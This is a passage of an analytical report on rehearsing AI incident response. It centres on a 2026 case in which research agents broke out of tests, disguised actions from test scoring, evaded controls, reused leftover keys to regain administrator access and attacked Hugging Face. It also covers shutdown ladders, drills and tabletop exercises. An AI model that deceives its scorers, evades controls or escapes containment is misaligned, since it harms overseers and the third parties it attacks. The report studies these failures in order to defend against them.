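The invented developer takes 6 hours to confirm the source. OpenAI had its own logs and still needed at least 12 hours, from the alert at midday on 19 July until some point on the 20th. If the invented developer also took 12 hours, its plan would take 27 hours and fail.

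OpenAI might have found out sooner. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later the companies discovered they had both found the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. A company under attack could shorten this step by sending such traces to every large developer on the first day.

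### Preserving the evidence

Responders often have to choose between keeping evidence and acting quickly. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal service in early July, it kept the old storage but cleared the live message board. After the attack, it locked away the model that had done most of the damage. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from running experiments on that model.

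Some of the evidence may also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions. The cases they found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out more sophisticated ones. The agents' written reasoning suggested that the disguises were meant for the software scoring the test, not for human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, so the two findings may concern different records. Before an incident, a developer needs to set up at least one log that its agents can't alter.

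There may be too much evidence for people to read. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. It then ran a model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model in advance. Otherwise, they may have to look for one during the six hours set aside for confirming the source.

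### Restricting or withdrawing the model

The research model mainly responsible for the attack had no customers, so OpenAI could shut it down without disrupting anyone else's work. Even so, OpenAI took a long time to be sure it had shut everything down. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on the 29th, ten days after the first tests were stopped. All of this was on systems OpenAI controlled. In the invented case, the agents are on other people's machines, so players should be sceptical if the developer claims to have found them all by hour 14.

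GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and notes that the commercial version has safeguards the test version lacked. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI added the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. These could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by more than a hundredfold.

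If this result holds up, a developer may be able to restrict a model instead of withdrawing it, which would harm customers much less. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself and would lose money if it had to withdraw a model. A hundredfold reduction could also still leave a serious risk if customers run millions of sessions a day.

Withdrawing a model can be dangerous when customers depend on it. Suppose the operator in the invented case uses the developer's agents to help run the payments network. Revoking the agents' access would leave the operator without some of the help it needs for the repair. If restoring the network then took 20 hours, the whole plan would take 31. Planners should ask each important customer how long it can manage without the model, and include the answer in the timetable.

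A developer can't recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep running it. Since the removal may never be complete, no other action in the timetable should depend on it. Planners have to rely on protecting the systems under attack, such as by fixing the exploited flaw or changing stolen passwords.

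Hugging Face had to respond without knowing which model was attacking it. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It cut off the attack a week before OpenAI identified the source, so a response doesn't always have to wait for confirmation.

### Graded responses to loss of control

A developer can stop its own agents, but some incidents could require governments to shut down networks or power supplies. Gruetzemacher matches increasingly severe responses to his three classes of loss of control. He also distinguishes cases in which AI systems work against their operators from accidents in which systems interact too quickly or too closely for people to supervise.

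| Class | If the AI system resists control | If the loss of control is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor it more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI systems against it | Use automatic kill switches, isolated environments and points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Divide or shut down networks, deny it computing power, coordinate between countries | Order emergency shutdowns, divide national networks, control access to computing power |
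| 2 | Shut down critical infrastructure such as power and production | Shut down systems in several countries and cut the links between them |

For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear plants use them to shut down reactors. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the AI system disconnected. For a system that resists, he recommends a series of escalating measures, with increasingly senior people authorising each step. Nobody should reverse a step until they have checked that the threat is gone.

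A circuit-breaker removes the decision from the longest chain in the timetable, while a ladder can add a decision at every step. If the developer in the invented case had to go through three steps, with a two-hour decision at each, it would spend 6 hours deciding instead of 2. The plan would then take 25 hours, not counting the time needed to see whether each step had worked.

One remedy is to make severe measures less harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that food, medicine and essential services will still be available. They might also decide sooner. In the invented case, an operator with a standby payments system would have less reason to delay disconnecting the main one.

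It is harder to work out which kind of incident is under way. The July attack looked partly like an accident, because hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to coordinate. But they also got around controls and found new routes when staff closed the old ones. Accounts of their purpose still differed in August. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how its scoring worked. Responders can't wait weeks to settle that question. They would do better to check whether the agents adapt to each countermeasure and, if so, keep restrictions in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

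### Warning those affected

A developer may not know whom to warn. OpenAI found that its agents had used accounts or systems belonging to customers of other companies on their way to Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms. If a developer waits for a complete list before warning anyone, the first victims will go the longest without a warning.

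Hugging Face's notice of 16 July is a good example of an early warning. The company said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to review recent activity on their accounts. Users could do both without knowing who was behind the attack.

Responders also need a safe way to talk to one another. During the attack, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have been able to read any plans staff discussed there. A printed list of phone numbers would avoid this risk.

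A warning can itself cause harm. In the invented case, if a tenth of the 5 million users respond by withdrawing $100 each, the banks will have to find $50 million in cash. The operator should therefore call the banks before it warns the public.

### Reporting to the authorities

The main reporting deadlines for developers of frontier models range from one to 15 days. New York's rule is not yet in force, and the EU deadlines come from the code of practice.

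| Place | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Generally 72 hours |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU | Death | 10 days |
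| EU | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These periods generally run from when the developer learns about the incident, not from when the harm begins. If a five-day period had started when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, its report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore report very late without missing a deadline. It isn't clear that California's law required a report about the July attack, since nobody was hurt.

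The industry has argued against overly tight deadlines. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that requiring a root-cause explanation on a short deadline will produce unreliable reports or overburden the people writing them. The forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have an interest in longer deadlines, but the point is reasonable. OpenAI published its full technical account 37 days after it linked its agents to the attack. A regulator could ask for a short first report with only what the developer knows, and for the root cause later.

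The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond. An agency needs staff who can act on the reports it receives. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible for the attack. However, neither company has described any action by the authorities that helped contain it.

The timetable should schedule reporting in parallel with the main chain of response steps. If the engineer stopping the agents also has to spend an hour writing to a regulator, payments will resume an hour later.

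### Recovering without starting again

In early July, OpenAI lifted its restrictions too soon and had something close to the relapse that Gruetzemacher warns about. It took the compromised service offline on the 5th, blocked the known weaknesses and removed the exposed credentials. It told the service's supplier about a flaw on the 6th and resumed the tests on the 7th, and agents were on the internet again by the 8th.

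OpenAI repaired the service but did not change the model, and once the tests resumed, the agents found other weaknesses. OpenAI's later investigation found that the model had increasingly learned during training to probe its surroundings and share information through unapproved channels. This suggests that quick resets suit accidents whose cause disappears when people disconnect the system, but not cases caused by a tendency the model has learned.

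Material left over from one incident can also help start another. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. In the invented case, the 10 hours for restoring the network should therefore include a search for anything the agents left behind.

After the attack, OpenAI was more cautious. It restarted research work case by case under new restrictions and paused some of the training of its latest models. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. An AI developer can delay research for weeks, but the operator of a payments network can't take that long. The operator could first reconnect a single town and watch for new attacks, but this would use up some of the same 10 hours.

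### What earlier thresholds would have changed

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company accepts much of this. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could have".

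A threshold for pausing training might have changed the most in late May. If the team that saw the forbidden internet access had been required to pause, OpenAI might have found out why its agents were cheating before they learned to do it more often. The model that drove the attack was still in training in May and June. But a pause would have helped only if staff had understood what they were seeing, and the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July still did not know how significant the message board was.

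On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, on-call staff investigated and decided that the test could continue. If a rule had required them to stop any test whose agents had left their permitted systems, they would have had to stop this one. Stopping that run would not have been enough if they had then started another with the same model and the same weaknesses.

The response had already started by 5 July, so a stricter rule for restarting the tests would have made more difference than an earlier trigger. For example, OpenAI could have required every team that had reported unusual behaviour since May to agree before the tests resumed. Someone might then have connected the message board with the internet access.

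OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which uses AI to check a model's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On 19 July, staff stopped the first tests five hours and 34 minutes after an alert, so a day's warning would probably have been enough if they had responded as quickly. But OpenAI estimated the warning time after the break-in, using monitors it had improved once it knew what to look for. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had made the same decision as on 27 June.

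A new rule partly deals with this. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting the problem. If both time limits had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have paused the activity by 13:03. A pause that took effect immediately could have stopped the agents from reading 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems at 14:43. It would have been too late to help Hugging Face, where the attack had ended six days earlier.

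None of these thresholds would have fixed the flaws in Hugging Face's systems or removed the users' credentials already exposed on the internet. Someone else could have exploited both, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Hugging Face therefore needed its own threshold. The attack began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

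The warning signs also look clearer now than they would have at the time. OpenAI found that most of the cheating in its training runs was much more ordinary, such as looking up answers on public websites, and that cheating is hard to distinguish from a clever shortcut. It has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a rule strict enough to stop the test on 27 June would have stopped one harmless test a month or dozens a day.

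## Running the rehearsal

A fault tree and a timetable would spoil an exercise if the players saw them, because together they reveal what goes wrong and when. The organisers therefore choose one route to the failure state and turn its events into injects, which they give to the players one at a time.

In the invented case, the team might start with the fault that disables both the monitoring and the stop mechanism, since this route accounts for 65% of the risk. Its first sign is also easy to miss, because a log stops updating hours before any payment fails.

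### Writing the injects

An inject should give participants only what would reach them in reality, in the same form, so that they have to work out what it means. "A shared fault has disabled both safeguards" would be a bad inject, because nobody at the developer would receive that message. The engineer on call would see a log whose last entry was 40 minutes old, and she might assume that a colleague was doing maintenance.

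The four injects below are invented. The times count from the last completed payment.

| Time | Inject | Who receives it | Decision it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours before | The log of the agents' activity has not updated for 40 minutes | Developer's engineer on call | Whether to treat the silence as the loss of two safeguards and warn the network's operator |
| Hour 0 | Payments stop, although the operator's own equipment looks healthy | Operator's duty manager | Whether to call the developer before knowing the cause |
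| Hour 9 | Someone has used an agent's password inside the payments network. The chief executive is on a flight until hour 15 | Developer's chief technology officer | Whether to stop every agent, including those that customers depend on, without the chief executive |
| Hour 14 | The developer reports that all its agents have stopped. A minute later, an agent's password is in use on an unknown machine | Operator's head of payments | Whether to start restoring payments or first revoke every password |

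Most decisions have a deadline, which the organisers take from the timetable and keep to themselves. For example, the operator must call the developer by hour 3, and the developer must decide what to do by hour 11. A correct decision that comes too late still counts as a failure.

In the last inject, any delay at hour 14 means missing the 24-hour limit, but a restart may not be safe yet. The organisers want to find out who decides whether to restart and whether the deadline pushes that person into an unsafe restart.

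Players may also do better than the organisers expect. If the engineer warns the operator as soon as she sees the silent log, the operator could block the agents before payments stop. The organisers should allow this, because if the disaster happens whatever anyone does, nobody can tell which decision would have prevented it.

If each of four decisions has two outcomes, there are 16 possible stories, and few organisers have time to write them all. It is easier to keep a short list of facts, such as whether the agents still have valid passwords, and have an engineer update it after each decision. The facilitator can then change the next inject to match.

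### What the players know

A duty manager who knows that AI agents will turn out to be responsible will call the developer in the first minute, and the organisers won't learn how long she would otherwise have taken. Hiding the ending is awkward, though, because the engineers who traced the causes are often the people who would handle the incident. They could help run the exercise while their deputies play, which would also test the deputies. Or the organisers could prepare all three routes on the fault tree and draw one by lot on the morning of the exercise.

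Players also know they are in an exercise, so they expect every alert to matter, although most alerts outside exercises may be false alarms. Organisers can make players less certain by adding a few harmless injects, such as a login by an engineer who forgot to update the approved list.

Each role should receive only its own information, which is easiest to arrange with separate rooms and telephones. If the developer and the operator share a table, they will probably combine their evidence within minutes, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face took three days to do so after first making contact in July.

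### Recording the time

For every inject, a notetaker should record when the player received it, when the player decided what to do, and when the person who had to carry out the decision learned of it. If the player took a long time to decide, they may have lacked information or authority. If the decision took a long time to reach the person carrying it out, the company may need a better way to pass on orders.

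Fitting a long incident into an afternoon distorts these times. The invented case runs for 27 hours from the silent log to the failure state. If the organisers compress that into four hours, a ten-minute discussion uses up more than an hour of the scenario. They would do better to run each decision in real time and skip the hours in between. Then, if the developer takes 35 minutes to decide whether to stop its agents, the organisers can compare that with the two hours in the timetable. The decision would probably take longer in a real incident, because at an exercise everyone is already in the building, awake and expecting a call.

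### Discussions and drills

In a tabletop exercise, an engineer announces that she is stopping the agents, and the facilitator usually accepts that they have stopped. In a drill, she gives the order through the real stop mechanism, and two minutes later somebody counts the agents still running.

The drill may reveal that her password expired last month, that the order doesn't reach one of the data centres, or that a program designed to keep services running restarts every agent she stops. Players can't raise these problems in a discussion if none of them knows the problems exist. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions, without details, that a startup had to pause its testing because a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. OpenAI might have discovered before the July attack that its list of related models was incomplete if staff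 had practised shutting them all down.

A drill's design depends on how the developer stops its agents. At OpenAI, where people decide whether to pause the agents, a drill would mostly measure how long those people take to decide. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff there could start a drill by planting suspicious behaviour to see whether the monitors flag it and how soon anyone responds.

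One successful drill proves little. If a stop mechanism fails with probability q each time, the chance that it passes n independent drills in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

A mechanism that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing ten drills in a row. Ten successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about one in four at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer would need 29 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 10%, the figure in the invented case, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

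A developer could reach such numbers only if software ran most of the drills on test agents and staff joined a few. The calculation also holds only if the drills resemble an emergency. An agent that recognises a drill might obey a stop order that it would evade in a real emergency.

Drills can cause harm too. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test in 1986. An AI developer could first practice stopping agents that do no real work, then warn customers and stop a small group of live agents at a quiet hour. The warning makes the drill less realistic, but stopping some live agents is the only way to learn whether customers can manage without them.

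### Exercises on the public record

The published AI exercises are discussions, and most come from RAND. The "AGI" in its "Day After AGI" series stands for artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours by October 2025, or 13 to 14 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

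In a typical session, players advise the US president on a crisis that develops over two turns. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Robot Insurgency" games, in which AI agents attack the United States. Later reports under the same title cover a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) and a foreign influence campaign (RAND's report on "Societal Warfare"). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's European arm adapted the format with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

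Two other organisers have published accounts. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation at a symposium in Washington.

| Exercise | Players | Length | Scenario | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
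| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 experts from government and industry | 4 hours | A cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system | Forwards |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Number not stated | Not stated | Ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer, then signs of foreign interference | Forwards |
| Robot Insurgency, four games from spring 2025 (Smith and colleagues) | 50 officials, former officials and analysts in total | 2 hours each | A cyberattack that turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Forwards, with a backward discussion in some games |
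| Societal Warfare, seven games, June 2025 to April 2026 (RAND) | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | 2 hours each | China exploits public anger about AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure | Forwards |
| Viral Uplift, ten games (Shenk and colleagues) | 119 officials, analysts and other experts in total | 2 hours each | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Forwards |
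| Germany, the Netherlands and France, three exercises (Shamir and colleagues) | 15 to 20 senior officials each | Two turns | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | Forwards |

### What the players found difficult

Players often lost time working out what they were facing. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, an attack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. If China was behind it, players thought the United States should prepare to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They didn't think the government could do both.

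They also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences around critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps can start before anyone has confirmed the source.

In the European exercises, officials debated whether the cyberattacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clear escalation triggers. In the Societal Warfare games, players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart in time to act.

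In all four Robot Insurgency games, players also questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vehicles, robots and other connected equipment. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical off switches into the equipment, in case the agents had taken over its software. Discussion alone can't settle these doubts. Somebody would have to run a drill, perhaps starting with one manufacturer's robots.

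Only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks that responders needed. The attack on Hugging Face later showed that this danger was realistic. Three groups missed it, which is a reason to run the same scenario more than once.

The European officials had no independent way to assess the fictional model, FlowGPT, and had to rely on its developer's account. The state had also funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost their influence over FlowGPT. Peter Huang, who took part in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, said that there was no plan or manual for any of the events it covered, and that writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible.

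According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency planned to turn lessons from its exercises into a playbook for sharing information and working together during AI security incidents. It tested a draft in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, and published the finished playbook in January 2025.

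It is harder to tell what went wrong during the exercise. CISA initially kept the details of the first scenario private, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as standard practice, but later released the scenario. The agency's announcement includes enthusiastic statements from executives at ten companies, but none of them mentions a mistake or a slow decision.

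### How much the RAND games show

The Robot Insurgency games show what players wanted to do, not what would have worked. The second turn begins a week later, and the agents have spread around the world regardless of what players decided in the first. Smith and colleagues had notetakers record what players argued about and the capabilities and plans they wanted, but don't report how long each decision took. A planner therefore can't use the results to check a timetable.

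The mix of players also matters, because analysts' ideas may be just as good as officials' but their behaviour is weaker evidence of how a real government would act. Of the 50 people who took part, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and in one game nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Only the fourth game was played entirely by current and former government officials.

Smith and colleagues planned to give some future players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups decide faster or choose better responses than earlier groups, that would suggest the capability is worth paying for. The comparison would be more convincing if RAND assigned similar players to each version of the exercise.

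The games came closest to working backwards after the scenario had ended, when teams in some games considered what people could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or reduce its effects. In two games, this led players to discuss fitting shutdown switches to many kinds of connected product, and they raised concerns about security and civil rights. But RAND had written the crisis in advance, and Smith and colleagues do not describe the teams tracing its causes systematically or calculating when each response had to start.

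An organiser could turn this discussion into a second exercise. The players would take the 26 deaths in Los Angeles as the failure state, trace several routes to them, and find the last moment when someone could have blocked each route. A new group could then rehearse one of those routes without knowing how it ended.

### What companies rehearse

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI incident. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) reproduces the report. The executives think the most likely incident is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water. They expect the public to revolt against AI, and they assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to restrict it. The planning includes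 worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that teams at the company "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The company says it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable and uses them to prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios doesn't report who takes part, how long the exercises last or what anyone has learned from them. It describes planning that works forwards, from an incident to its political consequences.

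Axios may also have described two different activities. OpenAI's statement is about exercises for its teams, while most of the report is about executives planning for a political crisis. OpenAI's engineers could be practising how to stop its agents even if its executives are mainly preparing for hearings in Congress, though the statement does not settle this.

The executives consider both agents that escape from a test and people who misuse models that are already available. These cases are easy to confuse. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* attributes recent breaches at two South Korean banks to rogue AI agents, but the Axios report describes a human hacker who allegedly used AI tools, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cases need different rehearsals because a developer can practise stopping its own agents but cannot stop a model that a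 criminal has downloaded. Banks and other likely targets need to rehearse their own defences against that kind of misuse.

### What developers have promised

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to developing "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and updated it three more times by the end of May. The public history of the policy, which Anthropic (2023) keeps up to date, describes changes to thresholds, safety reports and outside reviews, but does not mention any drills or their results.

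That history does include an October 2024 description of planned security measures, which Anthropic called non-binding. Outside experts would simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders, and the company would plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. These measures could test whether staff notice a theft in progress, which is part of a response, but not whether anyone can stop an agent that has already escaped.

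Other developers' policies specify who has to approve a response. *all the labs ai safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google DeepMind's policy that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This may be sensible when the model reaches the threshold during testing and nobody is in immediate danger. If the company used the same process during an attack, it would need to know how long the council takes to meet on a Sunday night. It could find out with a drill in which someone only calls the members.

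No frontier developer appears to have published how long a drill took or what failed in it. Companies may need to withhold details such as which data centre missed the stop order, but they could publish the number of drills, the typical time to stop the agents and the number of faults fixed. Anthropic disclosed similar lapses in 2024, when it reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

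### Preparation or politics

Critics writing on two partisan websites argue that the planning Axios reported serves the companies' political interests. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) considers it revealing that the companies want to help shape the laws that would follow a disaster. It adds that the companies might face demands to stop selling dangerous capabilities while they argue that only their products can contain the danger. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* claims that the companies' "education" is an effort to stave off regulation.

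Both articles rely on the Axios report for their account of the planning, which supports only part of the criticism. It says that executives want to shape legislation, but not that they want to weaken it. Some critics instead accuse the industry of wanting more regulation. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would sideline its competitors. He was talking about the company's public warnings, so his accusation is not evidence about its exercises.

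The companies also have a reasonable case for briefing Congress. After a disaster, lawmakers would have to act quickly on a technology that many of them don't know well, and a bad law could make the next incident harder to contain. Developers know their systems better than anyone else. But they have a large financial interest in what Congress decides, so lawmakers should hear from independent experts as well.

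The failure state would show which purpose an exercise serves. Players who work back from "Congress shuts down our business" can count a persuasive briefing as a successful response, while players who work back from the loss of the water supply have to find a way to protect or restore it. After the second kind of exercise, a company should be able to point to a change it made, such as repairing a stop mechanism or letting an engineer use it without asking permission.

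## Evidence that exercises improve readiness

*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a pandemic exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but no emergency had tested them yet. Participants who discover a serious fault during an exercise might reasonably finish it less confident.

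Organisers can look for better evidence than confidence. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

| Evidence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Players feel better prepared | The exercise may have been easy |
| Players find faults | Nobody may repair them |
| Staff repair the faults | The repairs may not work under pressure |
| Players decide faster in a repeat | They may have learned the exercise, not the job |
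| Responders do well in a real event | They might have done as well without the exercise |

The number of faults an exercise finds is hard to interpret by itself, because a short list could mean that the organisation was well prepared or that the scenario was easy. Finding gaps is the main reason for working backwards, but *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated them lowest for identifying key gaps.

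### What the reviews measured

Most studies of exercises collect the weaker kinds of evidence. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of exercises about treating casualties before they reach hospital. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise, ten what they learned, and eight how they performed during it. Only two measured what participants did afterwards at work, and three measured results for their organisations or patients. One of the 13 was a randomised trial. The review excluded corporate and cybersecurity exercises without a medical component, so its findings may not apply to an AI developer.

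*Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of training for disasters that injure many children. Participants gained knowledge and skills, and some kept them for six months, but the studies had a high or very high risk of bias. In one study, the average quiz score rose from 49% to 73% four months after the training, but only 14 of the 42 participants took the later quiz. If the other 28 had returned to an average of 49%, the whole group would have averaged 57%.

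Two broader reviews have similar limits. Ten of the 15 articles in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* each describe a single exercise. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and concludes that there is "no doubt" exercises are an excellent tool, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that they need more rigorous evaluation.

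Repeated exercises provide better evidence. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each ran two exercises at least four months apart. Staff completed 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second, and the time needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. Between the exercises, three pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan. The study therefore followed faults from discovery to repair to retest, which few others did. But it covered only four pharmacies, and staff may have improved partly by learning what the assessors wanted to see.

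One American children's hospital held weekly "disaster huddles" for 26 weeks, averaging seven minutes each. Baxter and colleagues reported that staff got better at carrying out the critical actions but did not get significantly faster.

Neither Prashanth and colleagues nor Baxter and colleagues describe any study that compares how people perform after backward-working exercises and after forward ones. The randomised trial used "backward design", but this is a teaching method, and the trial's organisers built the exercise around gaps they already knew about. The nearest thing to such a comparison is probably the experiment in which army cadets committed fewer fouls in the field after a pre-mortem, but that tested a way of planning rather than rehearsing. The case for working backwards therefore still rests mainly on argument.

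### Two months before the Manchester bombing

Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to compare many responses with and without exercises. The United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* finds that much of the evidence that disaster response has improved is anecdotal.

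Events in Manchester in 2017 came close to a natural test of whether exercises improve readiness. In March, 108 health workers discussed how to use a new plan for dividing casualties among hospitals. A week later, health services practised the plan in real time, with an imagined suicide bombing and gun attack at the city's airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

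Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and reported following the plan they had practised and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises.

Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", but their survey mainly measured responders' opinions of their own training and performance. The first exercise was mainly for commanders, who might have felt better prepared anyway. The study makes it plausible that the exercises helped, but it can't show by how much.

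### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than 300 people from federal, state and local organizations spent a week planning for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving hurricane flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation after landfall. Planners usually write a plan and then test it, but these planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write the plan.

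The US Senate committee that investigated the disaster devoted a chapter, *Hurricane Pam*, to what happened in between. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) considered the first proposal too expensive, so state officials cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the committee that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, less than 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. Senator Susan Collins complained at a hearing that the session did not take place until July 2005, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

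At that session, participants worked out that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers had to be in position 50 hours before the storm arrived. A backward-working exercise should produce this kind of response sequence. But the participants also judged transport planning to be less than 10% complete, and the city's emergency chief told them he did not have enough qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses. A contractor delivered the draft transport plan to FEMA two days before Katrina struck, about when the buses should have been in position.

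The parts of the plan that people had worked out in more detail did help. Rescue crews followed an idea from the exercise by carrying people to the nearest dry ground and leaving others to take them on to medical centres. This saved thousands of people, but many then waited there for days without food or water because no vehicles came.

State and local officials defended the exercise, saying that responders had used its ideas. The president of the company that ran it said it had saved lives, though she had an interest in saying so. The Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, acknowledges that officials used some of the draft plans with some success, but finds that they ignored or neglected many of the warnings.

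### Exercise Cygnus

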